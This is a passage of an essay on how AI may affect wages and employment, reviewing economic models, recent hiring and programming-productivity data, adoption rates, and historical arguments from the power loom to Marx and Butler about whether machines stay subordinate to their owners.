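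Amodei adds that even small costs of dealing with people could wipe out the gains from trade. If checking a person's lesson plan costs more than 10p, a school has no reason to buy it. A legal minimum wage would not help this person, because no employer would hire them at that wage.

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, explains how such low wages could arise across a whole economy. AI workers add to the supply of labour, and each extra worker adds less to output if land, factories and roads do not grow as fast. Suppose labour accounts for 60 per cent of income, other capital for 30 per cent and land for 10 per cent. If AI multiplies the labour supply by 100 while capital grows tenfold and land stays the same, the standard formula Barnett uses gives a wage of about a third of its former level. If capital also grows a hundredfold, the wage still falls by 37 per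 cent.

Better technology could make up for this, and Barnett thinks it may do so for many years. His long-run pessimism depends on technology eventually reaching physical limits. He notes that productivity growth of just 1 per cent a year would multiply output per worker by about 10¹²⁹ over 30,000 years, which is hard to believe. That is a good argument about the very distant future, but it has little bearing on the next few decades. He also estimates a one-in-three chance that wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years, though he acknowledges that this is a guess.

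### Weak links

People may also keep their value because production is only as good as its weakest part. A faulty rubber seal destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, however well the rest worked. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, notes that a computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. If software accounts for 2 per cent of an economy's costs and becomes free, the economy can produce only about 2 per cent more with the same resources.

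Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, test this view against American economic history. They find that machines have improved at individual tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people. Automation therefore helps mainly by moving tasks from slowly improving people to quickly improving machines. According to *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), Markus' Academy's summary of a discussion with the two economists, automation accounts for about half of past growth.

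Jones and Tonetti's model still predicts slow gains from AI, because the tasks that machines cannot yet do hold back the rest. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, quotes their results, in which output is 4 per cent higher by 2040 and explosive growth might not be detectable until after 2100. They call their draft preliminary, and it relies on data about machines that mostly could not learn.

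Weak links raise the pay of the people who work on them. In the wage table above, they are why pay rises above £60 an hour when only a fifth of tasks need people and machines are plentiful. But high pay also gives companies a reason to automate those tasks next. Just as the handloom weavers' high wages encouraged manufacturers to buy power looms, the expense of work that AI models cannot yet do encourages AI companies to collect training examples of it.

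Weak links are therefore a better reason to expect delay than permanent protection. The delay could be long if the remaining tasks are hard for machines to learn, and it could give workers and governments time to adapt. But it helps only people who can do the remaining work. In a version of Korinek and Suh's model in which workers have different skills, a shrinking group earns more and more, while everyone else earns no more than it would cost to use a machine instead.

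### Human service and physical work

Customers may prefer a person for some services even when a machine is just as capable. People still watch human chess players, although computers have been stronger for decades. Korinek and Suh use the term "nostalgic jobs" for work that society chooses to leave to people, such as the work of priests, judges and lawmakers. In their model, enough of these jobs can keep wages growing even when full automation is technically possible.

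Amodei is less sure of his reply here than elsewhere. He says that many people find AI more patient than a therapist, and that his own sister preferred Claude's bedside manner to her doctors' during a difficult pregnancy. Restrepo asks whether parents would refuse a much better AI doctor for a sick child because it lacked the human touch. Most probably would not, but people buy medical care for its results, while a wedding guest or a football supporter cares more about who is taking part.

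The number of such jobs matters as much as whether they exist. Chess supports only a few professionals, while care work could employ far more. But if millions of former office workers applied for care jobs, wages would fall unless demand for care also grew. *On comparative advantage and AGI* rightly says that no economic law ensures that there will be enough jobs for everyone who wants one, or that those jobs will pay well.

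Physical work gives people another advantage, at least for now. Brynjolfsson notes that evolution prepared people for tasks such as comforting a baby or picking the ripest blueberry, which are difficult for machines. A company can copy software almost instantly, but it has to build each robot from metal, motors and batteries. But Amodei argues that AI will speed up the design of robots and then control them, so people may not keep this advantage for long. A commenter on *AGI will not make labor worthless* points out that the world already makes about 90 million cars a year, so it could eventually make robots on a similar scale.

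AI could affect physical workers even without large numbers of robots. If it takes over office work first, people who lose their jobs may retrain as plumbers, electricians or carers. Existing plumbers could then lose income to the added competition long before robots can mend pipes. Similarly, overcrowding in handloom weaving lowered weavers' pay before there were many power looms.

### The comparison with horses

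In 1983 the economist Wassily Leontief compared the future of workers with that of farm horses, which tractors had replaced. Earlier machines, such as railways, had created more work for horses, because goods had to get to and from the stations. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in the late 1910s. By 1960, after the spread of cars, lorries and tractors, it had about 3 million.

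A horse always had a comparative advantage over a tractor in some task, meaning it could do that task while giving up less other work. This did not save horses, because a horse's work was often worth less than its feed. Horses also could not move into new occupations as people can. This ability has protected workers so far, but it would protect them much less if AI could learn the new occupations too.

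The comparison with horses is weaker outside work. Owners stopped breeding horses when the animals were no longer useful, but people are not kept for their usefulness. People can own shares, houses and pensions, so some would gain from the machines that replaced them. Most adults can also vote for taxes and benefits, which the handloom weavers could not. Barnett accepts that people could live well on other income even if wages fell below subsistence.

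Being customers gives workers only limited protection, because businesses can sell to the owners of machines instead. A person with no wage and no property has little influence on what an economy produces, whatever their wants. Such a person would depend on political decisions, and Brynjolfsson warns that people whose work nobody needs have little power to stop others from changing those decisions.

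### Learning what people cannot explain

The philosopher Michael Polanyi observed that we know more than we can tell. For instance, most people can recognise a friend's face but cannot state the rules they use. In his earlier account of routine tasks, Autor treated such tacit knowledge as a limit on what computers could do. He argued in a 2024 essay on rebuilding middle-class jobs that AI overcomes this limit by learning from examples.

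Autor drew the hopeful conclusion that AI could help people with moderate training do work that now requires rare experts. His example is the nurse practitioner, an American nurse with extra training who can diagnose illnesses and prescribe medicines, which only doctors could once do. With good AI advice, more nurses might do more of this work, which would raise their pay and make medical care cheaper.

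Whether this happens depends on how much the nurse adds. If AI suggests a diagnosis but a nurse has to examine the patient and judge whether the suggestion makes sense, the nurse and the AI are complements, meaning each makes the other more valuable. If the system becomes reliable enough to decide alone, the hospital may need the nurse only for the physical parts of the job. AI's ability to learn tacit knowledge could lead to either outcome, so Autor's claim that AI has this ability is more secure than his hope that it will help workers.

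Brynjolfsson wants developers to aim for AI that complements people instead of imitating them. He imagines that Daedalus, the inventor of Greek legend, had built machines to do all the work of ancient Greece. The Greeks would have had endless leisure and plenty of pottery and tunics, but no modern medicine. Most economic value since then has come from new goods and services, and he reports that about 60 per cent of people now work in occupations that did not exist in 1940. He thinks businesses still prefer to replace workers because replacing a worker with a machine is simpler than redesigning a company.

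The example works because Daedalus's machines can do only the work that Greeks already did. A machine that could also invent medicines and then staff the hospitals would produce new goods without creating new work for people. The case for complementing workers is therefore most convincing while AI still can't do some important tasks. In 2022 Brynjolfsson cited a study of 950 occupations that found none in which machine learning could do every task, but that study came before today's AI agents.

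A machine that complements everyone is also difficult to design. The spinning jenny complemented weavers and replaced hand spinners. An AI system that helps nurses diagnose illnesses may reduce the demand for doctors. Developers can still choose which workers to help, but they cannot stop a customer from using the same system to cut staff. Amodei says AI companies can encourage customers to do more with the same number of people, although he expects the market to produce staff cuts as well and thinks such efforts mainly gain time.

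Brynjolfsson's argument about bargaining power is stronger. A skilled worker takes her knowledge with her when she leaves, so her employer has a reason to pay her well and listen to her. Once a company has trained an AI system on records of her work, it can keep using much of that knowledge without her. She may lose bargaining power even if the system can't do her job alone, because the company can now replace her with someone less experienced.

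Governments could protect some work by limiting automation directly. Korinek and Suh simulate a government that slows automation to keep wages growing as fast as possible. In their example, the government has no reason to intervene for the first 14 years. After that, slowing automation keeps wages rising instead of collapsing. The policy reduces output only a little at first, but eventually it prevents almost all the output that full automation would have made possible.

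## What the evidence shows about AI and work so far

No country has yet had machines that could learn every new job. Economists can only check whether the first years of widespread AI use look like the start of an economy with such machines or like earlier mechanisation. They have less than four years of data, because OpenAI released ChatGPT, the first language model to be widely used by the public, in November 2022.

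### What each view predicts

The older models of labour-saving machines predict job losses where AI takes over tasks, but little early change in total employment. Work closely linked to the automated tasks may grow, as handloom weaving did when yarn became cheap. Larger gains in output and wages should come slowly, because businesses need time to reorganise.

If AI substitutes for labour in general, many occupations should lose jobs, including the ones that displaced workers would normally move into, and new kinds of work should not make up for the losses. The first losses could look the same whether or not this is true, because even an AI system that will eventually do everything would replace some jobs before others. How far the losses spread and who does the new work are therefore more informative.

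### Young workers in exposed occupations

Much of the debate is about payroll records from ADP, which pays wages on behalf of American employers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month at a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by their exposure to AI, meaning how susceptible their tasks are to language models.

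Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 11 per cent between November 2022 and June 2026, while employment in the other three groups grew by about 10 per cent. For every 100 jobs at the start, the exposed occupations had 89 at the end and the rest had 110. The much-quoted 19 per cent is how far 89 falls below 110, not the fall in young people's employment. The gap was 15 per cent in July 2025.

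Experienced workers in the same occupations show nothing comparable. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10 per cent. Across all ages, employment rose by about 4 per cent in the most exposed group and 6 per cent in the whole sample.

Employers mostly hired fewer young people and did not dismiss more of the ones they had. Base pay hardly changed in exposed occupations relative to others, although the records omit bonuses and shares. The number of handloom weavers, by contrast, kept growing while their pay collapsed. An employer could cut a weaver's piece rate from one week to the next, but few employers today cut salaries, so a fall in demand is more likely to show up in hiring.

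Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used records of how people use Anthropic's Claude models. Employment among young workers fell most in occupations where users tend to hand whole tasks over to Claude. It was flat or rising where users mostly work alongside Claude, though newer usage data make this part of the pattern less clear. Older economic models predict losses in a few occupations and one age group, with growth elsewhere.

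The study discusses three weaknesses in the figures. One is that exposed occupations boomed during the pandemic, so part of their later decline was a return to normal. Relative to the least exposed group, young people's employment in the most exposed group had risen by about 13 percentage points by mid-2020. It has since fallen by about 30 points, to 17 points below its level before the pandemic.

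Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halves the estimated loss in the most exposed group since November 2022, from 18 percentage points to 9. Something other than AI may have hurt young graduates, or AI may be best at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach.

National data show a smaller effect too. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed groups was about 13 points in the ADP sample but only 2 in a large Census Bureau survey, which is too small to distinguish from zero. In professional, information and financial services, the gaps in the two sources are similar, at 23 and 21 points. The decline is therefore fairly well established in white-collar industries, but 19 per cent is probably too high for the country as a whole.

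### The remote-work explanation

Remote work may also be hurting young office workers' job prospects. A new employee who works from home is harder to supervise and learns more slowly, which gives employers a reason to prefer experienced workers. Lambert and Schindler (2026) point out in *The Broken Ladder* that the jobs people can do from home are largely the same ones that AI can help with. When occupations are ranked on each measure, the two rankings have a correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean an identical order.

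Lambert and Schindler studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. Taken separately, exposure to AI and exposure to remote work each predict a fall of about 5 percentage points in the share of new hires going to juniors. This figure compares occupations well above average in exposure, such as financial analysts, with occupations well below it, such as construction carpenters. When Lambert and Schindler put both exposures into one calculation, the effect of remote work remains, while that of AI shrinks sharply and often disappears.

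The timing also partly supports their explanation. Employ America's *Don't Blame AI for the Rise in Recent Graduate Unemployment* notes that only 3.7 per cent of American firms reported using AI in September 2023, and that recent graduates had been losing ground for years before that. The New York Fed, part of the US central bank, compared occupations with the same exposure to AI and still found differences between younger and older workers. It attributes some of the graduates' difficulties to remote work.

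The ADP data lead to a different conclusion. Allowing for remote work reduces the estimated loss in the most exposed group only from 18 points to 15. Exposed occupations also did worse among jobs that people cannot do from home, such as those of bank tellers and receptionists. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated Lambert and Schindler's calculation with payroll records, AI exposure still predicted a fall in junior hiring.

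The disagreement seems to come from the data. Lambert and Schindler rely on online CVs and classify juniors partly by job title, whereas the payroll study uses workers' ages and over-represents large firms. Remote work probably explains part of the decline in junior hiring, but it is a poor explanation for receptionists. It also does not easily explain why the gap was still widening in 2026, long after the shift to working from home.

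### Why graduate unemployment has not jumped

If AI were removing entry-level jobs faster than young people could find others, unemployment among new graduates should be rising. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for such a rise in the monthly survey used to calculate the official American unemployment rate. They focused on June, July and August 2026, when a new class was looking for work, and compared these months with earlier summers.

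According to the Greek news site Reporter.gr, unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 averaged 7.3 per cent that summer, higher than a year before but within the normal range. It did not rise significantly compared with the rate for older graduates or for young people without degrees. When Fairlie and Wu also counted graduates who wanted a job but were not actively searching, the rate was nearly two percentage points higher, but there was still no significant increase in 2026.

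Both this result and the 19 per cent gap can be correct. ADP's records count jobs in particular occupations, while the survey counts people without work. A graduate who hoped to become a programmer but took a warehouse job instead lowers employment in the exposed occupations without adding to unemployment. Young people's employment grew in the less exposed occupations, almost enough to make up for the losses, leaving total employment for the age group about 2 per cent lower. Monthly surveys also reach few people in any one age group and occupation, so they could miss a modest rise in unemployment.

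Other national figures also show local losses but little general change. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites studies from Denmark and the United States that found no clear link between AI and total employment. It also cites research on freelancers, which found that four months after ChatGPT appeared, writing jobs on one online platform had fallen by 2 per cent and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2 per cent. But demand for freelancers who could program machine-learning systems rose by 24 per cent.

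Some companies that use AI heavily are hiring more young people. NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a job* (2026) describes a study of more than 21,000 American firms by Ramp, which handles companies' spending, and Revelio Labs, which collects data on workforces. The firms that spent most on AI increased their entry-level staff by 12 per cent in the two years after adopting it. This is weak evidence that AI creates jobs, because a company that is growing quickly can afford both more software and more staff. It may also be taking customers from competitors, who then hire fewer people.

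### What happened to the work around programming

Software companies have adopted AI more extensively than most other businesses, so their experience provides early evidence of how automating one task affects the work connected to it. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output of pull requests within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a shared program, which a colleague normally reviews before the company accepts it.

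He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, examined 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at this company between January 2024 and April 2026. In the tenth month after the announcement, output per developer was nearly double the old level. To isolate AI's effect, they compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use it with the change among colleagues whose use stayed the same in those months. Output rose by about 12 per cent at first and kept rising with use. Their strictest comparison gives a gain of about 50 per cent at the levels of use they observed, and a doubling only after about nine months of use.

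The average pull request became larger, so the developers were not simply splitting their work into smaller pieces. But they chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, so the exact size of its effect is uncertain. The company was also keen on AI and paid for unlimited use, which makes it a favourable case. There was hardly any gain in its oldest code.

Faster coding roughly doubled the number of pull requests each reviewer had to handle. Cheap yarn had likewise created extra work for handloom weavers, which lasted for decades. At the software company, automated review covered more pull requests than human review within months of the announcement, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. The share of changes that developers later undid stayed about the same.

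Software created extra work and soon took over much of it, which is a small example of what people expect if AI substitutes for labour in general. One company cannot establish a rule, and its human reviewers were still busier than before. But the case suggests that the gap between automating one stage of production and the next could be much shorter than it was in cotton.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied a broader sample of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They measured commits, the changes a developer saves to a project. Tools that complete a line of code raised commits by 40 per cent. Adding agents that work interactively with the developer brought the rise to 140 per cent, and agents that work alone brought it to 180 per cent. Yet the developers started only 50 per cent more projects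 and published only 30 per cent more releases, according to MIT Sloan.

People still do much of the work between writing code and releasing a product, and AI has not sped that up nearly as much. Demirer and colleagues estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort at 0.25. This number measures how easily more of one can make up for a shortage of the other, and at zero it could not do so at all. A simple formula with the same elasticity shows how strong the limit is. Let *C* be the amount of coding, *H* the other human work and *R* the software released, and suppose that coding and human work count equally:

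*R* = [½ × *C*⁻³ + ½ × *H*⁻³]^(−1/3)

If *C* and *H* both start at 1, so does *R*. A 180 per cent rise in coding increases *C* to 2.8 and *R* to 1.24. Even unlimited code would raise *R* only to 1.26 unless people also did more of the other work. The calculated 24 per cent rise in *R* is close to the 30 per cent rise in releases that the study measured, although the equal weights are only an assumption.

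Demirer and colleagues found moderately more new apps on four app marketplaces, but no increase in total app use. If cheaper programming does not lead people to use more software, it will eventually reduce the demand for programmers. But app use is only a partial guide to the demand for software, because people have limited time to spend on their phones and companies commission a lot of software that never appears in an app store.

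### How quickly AI is spreading

Narayanan and Kapoor, who regard AI as a normal technology, would expect this gap between coding and releases. In their account, researchers first improve a method, then companies turn it into products and people begin to use them. Finally, organisations have to change their procedures, training and rules before they get most of the benefit. This last stage took decades with electricity. A factory owner could replace a steam engine with an electric motor fairly quickly, but the large gains came from giving each machine its own motor and rearranging the factory.

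Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish between using AI and relying on it. About 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, in August 2024. They quote an estimate that it assisted only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of all working hours.

The US Census Bureau regularly asks firms whether they use AI. The share answering yes rose from 3.7 per cent in September 2023 to about 10 per cent two years later. The Bureau then broadened the question from use in producing goods and services to use in any business function. Under the new wording, the share rose from 18 to 22 per cent in the eight months to about the middle of 2026. OpenAI reported 100 million weekly users of ChatGPT in November 2023 and 800 million in October 2025.

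To compare these rates with the spread of the power loom, one can calculate how long each number took to double on average:

doubling time = time elapsed × log 2 / log (final number / first number)

| Measure | First number | Final number | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power looms in Britain | 2,400 in 1813 | at least 100,000 in 1833 | about 3.7 years |
| US firms using AI, older Census question | 3.7% in September 2023 | about 10% in September 2025 | about 17 months |
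| ChatGPT's weekly users | 100 million in November 2023 | 800 million in October 2025 | about 8 months |

The number of power looms doubled about every 2.7 years until 1820 and about every 4.6 years after that, a slowdown that the average does not show.

ChatGPT's users multiplied more than five times as fast as power looms did, but the two counts measure different things. A manufacturer paid for each loom, housed it, powered it and ran it all day, so each one replaced a fairly predictable amount of hand weaving. A weekly user of ChatGPT may have asked only for a recipe that week. The count also leaves out a company that runs thousands of AI agents through other software, even if they do the work of a whole department.

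The Census series is closer to a measure of business use, but it counts a bakery that uses a chatbot to write advertisements the same as a bank that has automated its customer service. The best equivalent of a loom count would be the hours of work that AI does in place of people, but nobody has a reliable figure for that.

On these figures, Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the typical firm so far. More than three years after ChatGPT appeared, nearly four-fifths of American firms did not report using AI for any business function. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to take decades, but that looks less certain for software. At the company that asked its engineers to double their output, the share of pull requests labelled as AI's work rose from almost nothing to about 90 per cent during the study. Hospitals and building firms may well take longer than software companies, because programmers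 can test AI's work quickly and already do everything on computers.

### Why early figures fit both views

Handloom weavers were well paid in the 1790s, but their trade did not last. Likewise, higher employment in a profession that uses AI today could mean that AI has made the remaining tasks more valuable, but it would not show how long people will keep doing them.

An early fall in employment is not decisive either, because new jobs may take longer to appear in the statistics than job losses. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, explain that an established company can use AI almost at once to serve its existing customers with fewer staff. An entrepreneur with a new product must first develop it, test it and find customers, and may not hire anyone until much later.

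During the computing era, between 1978 and 1998, American firms founded before 1978 lost 5.7 million jobs, while newer firms gained 43 million. Anyone who followed only the older firms would have thought that employment was shrinking. Many other things changed in those twenty years, so computers did not necessarily cause the losses or the gains.

In Esposito and Zhang's model, a sudden improvement in AI cuts paid working hours by 4.6 per cent. If the same improvement spreads over seven years, hours fall by only about 0.25 per cent and recover after about seven years. They found no relation, up to early 2026, between an industry's exposure to language models and the jobs its workplaces gained or lost. Their model predicts this result, but they acknowledge that it would also appear if AI had no effect on employment.

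Both of them work at micro1, an AI company, and their model assumes that every task AI performs still takes some paid human time for review and correction. That describes most workplaces reasonably well now, but people who say AI will be able to do the new jobs too dispute this assumption.

AI had not caused mass unemployment in the United States by the summer of 2026, and the decline in junior hiring has gone on too long to be only the end of a pandemic boom. If AI is becoming a general substitute for labour, the losses should spread to experienced workers and to the occupations where young people are now finding jobs, and companies should increasingly give new kinds of work to AI from the start. If the older models are right, hiring for these new kinds of work should grow and continue even after AI has had time to learn them.

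Steady employment among experienced workers is only limited reassurance, because a cut in junior hiring would take years to reduce their numbers. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) asks how firms will develop the experts they still value if AI does the tasks juniors used to learn from. A profession that stopped recruiting 22-year-olds in 2023 would not run short of 35-year-olds until about 2036.

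## What it means for a machine to be subordinate

Employment figures are little help in deciding whether machines are still subordinate to the people who design and own them. The belief that machines are subordinate rests on an argument that seemed too obvious to spell out when the machine was a loom:

- A machine does only what people built it to do.
- Its builder made it to serve somebody's purpose.
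- Its owner can stop it and takes what it earns.
- The machine is therefore subordinate.

The conclusion follows only if "subordinate" means no more than the premises state. The premises also combine claims that can be true independently of each other. "What people built it to do" may mean that people specified the machine's actions, or that they can foresee them. Being able to stop a machine is also different from owning it, since a foreman can stop a loom that belongs to the mill. "Subordinate" therefore has five senses.

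| Sense | What it requires | Who or what fails the test |
|---|---|---|
| Design | People laid down what it does in each situation | A horse |
| Prediction | Its makers can foresee what it will do | A roulette wheel |
| Purpose | Its ends come from people | An enslaved worker, who has ends of his own |
| Command | People can redirect it and stop it | A cannonball in flight |
| Property | Someone owns it and answers for it | A hired worker |

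A roulette wheel fails only the test of predictability. Its maker designed every part, and its owner can stop it and keeps the winnings, but a casino's business depends on nobody being able to predict where the ball will land. Horses are a more mixed case. Marx, in *Capital Volume One*, called them the worst of the early sources of factory power, partly because a horse has a head of its own. A mill owner had not designed his horse and could not fully predict what it would do, but he owned it and could usually make it work.

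### Design and prediction

The power loom is clearly subordinate in the design sense, because its builder fixed its movements in metal. Some of those movements came from generations of weavers, who had worked out that the threads must part before the shuttle crosses. This fits Pasquinelli's argument that machines copy the way people already organise their work, an idea that his lecture *Vectors for Workers* (2025) traces back to Adam Smith. The design sense requires only that people laid down the machine's actions, whether or not all of them were engineers.

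The builder of a Jacquard loom did not know what it would weave. Cards for a common size of the mechanism had 400 positions for holes, so a card-maker could punch any of 2⁴⁰⁰ different cards, a number with 121 digits. In 1839 a workshop in Lyon used about 24,000 cards to weave a silk portrait of Jacquard, a design nobody had planned when the mechanism was new. But anyone with the cards and enough patience could have worked out which threads would rise at each pass of the shuttle, because the builder had fixed how the loom responded to a hole and the card-maker had fixed where the holes were. A machine's "makers" must therefore include the people who give it instructions as well as the people who build it.

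Prediction is harder to define. A reasonable standard for subordination is that the makers know how the machine will act when it works properly, and can trace a failure to its cause and correct it. Requiring perfect foresight would exclude almost every new machine. Cartwright designed every part of his first power loom but did not foresee that it would keep breaking the warp.

The steam-engine governor is a good test of this standard. James Watt began fitting governors to his engines in 1788. In the simplest kind, the spinning weights are two balls hanging from a pivot, and their position depends only on the speed:

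*h* = *g* / *ω*²

Here *h* is the height of the pivot above the balls, *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *ω* is the speed of rotation. At 60 turns a minute, *h* is about 25 centimetres. At 63 turns it is about 22.5 centimetres, and levers use those 2.5 centimetres of movement to close the steam valve a little.

An engineer could predict the balls' position at any steady speed, yet many engines with governors would not run steadily. They sped up, slowed down too much and sped up again, a fault that engineers called hunting. The physicist James Clerk Maxwell analysed this kind of instability in an 1868 paper, *On Governors*. In a simple model, the engine settles down only if:

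*a* × *b* > *c*

The friction that damps the balls' movement is *a*, the force that pulls them back into place is *b*, and *c* measures how strongly the engine and the governor affect each other. If *a* is 2, *b* is 3 and *c* is 4, *a* × *b* is 6, which is greater than *c*, and the engine settles. If better workmanship halves the friction, *a* × *b* falls to 3, which is less than *c*, and the engine hunts. A maker could therefore improve every part of a governor and end up with a less steady engine.

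For some decades, engineers fully controlled the design of a governor but only partly understood its behaviour. Maxwell's analysis helped to explain that behaviour, because each part did one simple thing and he could describe the whole governor in a few equations.

### Machines that regulate themselves

A governor adjusts an engine's steam supply without anyone's intervention, but it only holds the engine at a speed that somebody has chosen. A mill owner who wanted his looms to run faster could have the governor reset or the pulleys changed, and his engineman could shut off the steam altogether. A machine's ability to regulate itself did not prevent people from overriding it. Some boiler attendants tied down the safety valve, another self-regulating device, to get more pressure, and some of the boilers exploded.

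Steam power strengthened mill owners' command over their machinery, because command includes being able to start a machine as well as stop it. Marx points out that wind was too changeable to rely on and that a water wheel might stand idle in a dry season. A steam engine would run at any time of year for anyone who could buy coal.

Roberts's self-acting mule regulated a more complicated process. As yarn built up on a spindle, the winding had to change speed to keep the yarn tight without snapping it, and the mule made most of this adjustment. On many of these mules, the minder still altered the setting by hand during part of the winding. He also oversaw the piecers, cleaned the machine and stopped it when something went wrong. The mule had taken over the spinner's most skilled movements, but people still decided what yarn it should spin and whether the result was good enough to sell.

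Sakichi Toyoda's automatic loom of 1924 stopped itself when a warp thread broke. Earlier textile machines had done similar things. In 1867 Marx described a power loom that stopped when its weft ran out, and a machine for drawing out cotton that stopped when the strand broke. The owner's right to stop a machine is part of what makes it subordinate, so stopping seems a more serious power than adjusting a valve. Toyoda's loom did not weaken the owner's command, because Toyoda had decided which event would stop it, and a worker mended the thread and started it again. The owner's command would have been weaker if the loom had kept running after someone tried to stop it. He also benefited, because the loom no longer spoiled cloth while the weaver was looking elsewhere, so one weaver could tend many more looms.

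Self-regulation alone therefore leaves a machine subordinate in all five senses. People chose what the machine would respond to, how it would respond and what result it should maintain. They could foresee the response, at least once they understood faults such as hunting, and they could override it. Self-regulation did not change ownership either. The mill owner sold the cloth from a self-stopping loom just as he sold the cloth from an ordinary one. From 1844, British law made him responsible for fencing dangerous machinery. In 1929 Platt Brothers, a Lancashire machine maker, bought the rights to make Toyoda's loom.

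### Subordinate to whom

A machine can be entirely subordinate to its owner and still give the person working at it very little control. In *Politics*, Aristotle considered tools from the owner's side. He called a ship's rudder a lifeless instrument and the look-out man a living one, and described a slave as a living possession. He wrote that if every tool could do its own work, "obeying or anticipating the will of others", and shuttles could weave by themselves, master craftsmen would not need servants and masters would not need slaves.

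Aristotle's imaginary shuttles move on their own but are still completely subordinate. He even allowed them to act before anyone gave an order, so whose will they served mattered more to him than whether someone directed each step. In his comparison, slaves and shuttles are both property, but only the slave has ends of his own, which his master overrides by force and with the help of the law. Aristotle thought slavery was natural for some people, although he reported that others considered it unjust because it rested only on law and force.

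Mill owners still needed workers after shuttles began to cross the loom without being thrown by hand. Andrew Ure, a Scottish chemist who published an admiring book about factories in 1835, described the factory as workers skilfully tending a system of machines. He also described it as a "vast automaton" made up of mechanical organs and intellectual organs, which are the workers, all subordinate to a self-regulating moving force.

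Marx noticed that these descriptions are very different. He thought that Ure's picture of workers tending machines could fit any use of large-scale machinery, whereas the image of the automaton described what happened when capitalists owned it. Marx wrote that a craftsman uses his tool, but in the factory the machine uses the worker, who becomes the "living appendage" of a lifeless mechanism. In a passage from his earlier notebooks, which MR Online (2019) reprints, he similarly argued that the science that went into the machine is not in the worker's mind, and that the worker experiences it as an alien power.

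Marx thought the power belonged to the people who owned the machines, though his description can sound as if the machines were in charge. He wrote that workers needed time and experience to learn to distinguish machinery from the use that capital made of it, and to attack that use instead. A mill owner who set the speed of his engine set the speed of every loom it drove, and so controlled the working pace of hundreds of weavers without speaking to any of them.

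*Labor, Capital, and Machine* (Qin and Cheon, 2026) traces how later writers developed this idea. An employer buys a worker's time and has to find a way to turn it into effort. In a small workshop, he can do this in person, with threats and favours. The economist Richard Edwards used the term "technical control" for control through the design of the machinery and the flow of work, as on an assembly line. The same method later spread to offices, where software can count a clerk's keystrokes.

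### How far the loom set the weaver's pace

Lord Ashley, who campaigned for shorter factory hours, told the House of Commons in 1844 that power looms had sped up from 60 passes of the shuttle a minute in 1819 to 140 in 1842. He also said that a man following a pair of spinning mules had walked 8 miles a day in 1815 and 20 in 1832. Ashley had reason to choose striking figures, but mill owners did not deny that machines had become faster. One said in 1836 that workers had to be much more attentive than thirty or forty years earlier because the machines ran faster.

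Mill owners could not raise the speed of their machines indefinitely. The factory inspector Leonard Horner explained that an owner who ran them too fast lost more through breakages and bad work than he gained, and had to slow down again. Horner listed the workers' ability to keep up as one of the limits.

An experiment at Preston, which Marx also reports, suggests that weavers had some control over output even when the looms ran at a fixed speed. In April 1844 Robert Gardner cut the working day at his two mills from twelve hours to eleven. Conditions in the weaving department otherwise stayed the same. If the looms alone had determined output, it would have fallen by about a twelfth, but the weavers' average earnings rose from 10 shillings and 1½ pence a week to 10 shillings and 3½ pence. At unchanged piece rates, they made about 11 per cent more cloth an hour.

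Marx attributed this to the weavers working more steadily and wasting less time. The figures cover only ten weeks of the shorter day, and people may work unusually hard when they want an experiment to succeed. Still, the result is plausible because a loom stops whenever a thread breaks or a shuttle runs out. The engine determined how fast the loom ran, but the weaver had some influence over how much of the day it was running.

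Owners also bought machines to depend less on particular workers. The engineer James Nasmyth told an official inquiry that after the engineers' strikes of 1851 he had brought in self-acting machine tools that a boy could supervise. He cut his workforce of grown men from 1,500 to 750, and his profits rose considerably. Ure expected the self-acting mule to make owners less dependent on the mule spinners, whose strikes had led employers to ask Roberts for such a machine. He wrote that when capital enlisted science, "the refractory hand of labour will always be taught docility". Marx put the self-acting mule first among the inventions that employers had used as weapons against strikes, and quoted a claim that it led to the dismissal of most of the men.

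That claim proved largely wrong. The economic historian William Lazonick argued in 1979 that men kept their place on the self-acting mule through most of the nineteenth century. Employers relied on the minder to recruit, supervise and pay the piecers, and did not want to do this work themselves. The minders also formed strong unions, which bargained over piece rates.

The self-acting mule was subordinate to its owner in all five senses, but it did not give him the docile workforce he had hoped for. Nasmyth's machine tools came much closer to doing so. How much power a machine gave its owner over his workers depended on whether they could still do something he needed and how well they were organised.

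### Butler's objection

Samuel Butler's *Darwin Among the Machines* suggested that the owners might be losing control as well. This satirical letter, published in June 1863 in The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, treats machines as a new kingdom of life. People build more of the most useful machines and improve them, so human use does for machines what natural selection does for animals. Butler thought the self-regulating power people were adding to machines would one day serve the machines as intellect has served the human race.

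Butler describes machines as living creatures, but his argument does not require them to want anything. He argues that more people every day spend their lives tending or improving machines. Machines still depend on people for fuel, repairs and the making of new machines, so he expects them to treat people kindly, as people treat horses and dogs. He then calls for the destruction of every machine, and adds that if this is impossible, people's servitude has already begun.

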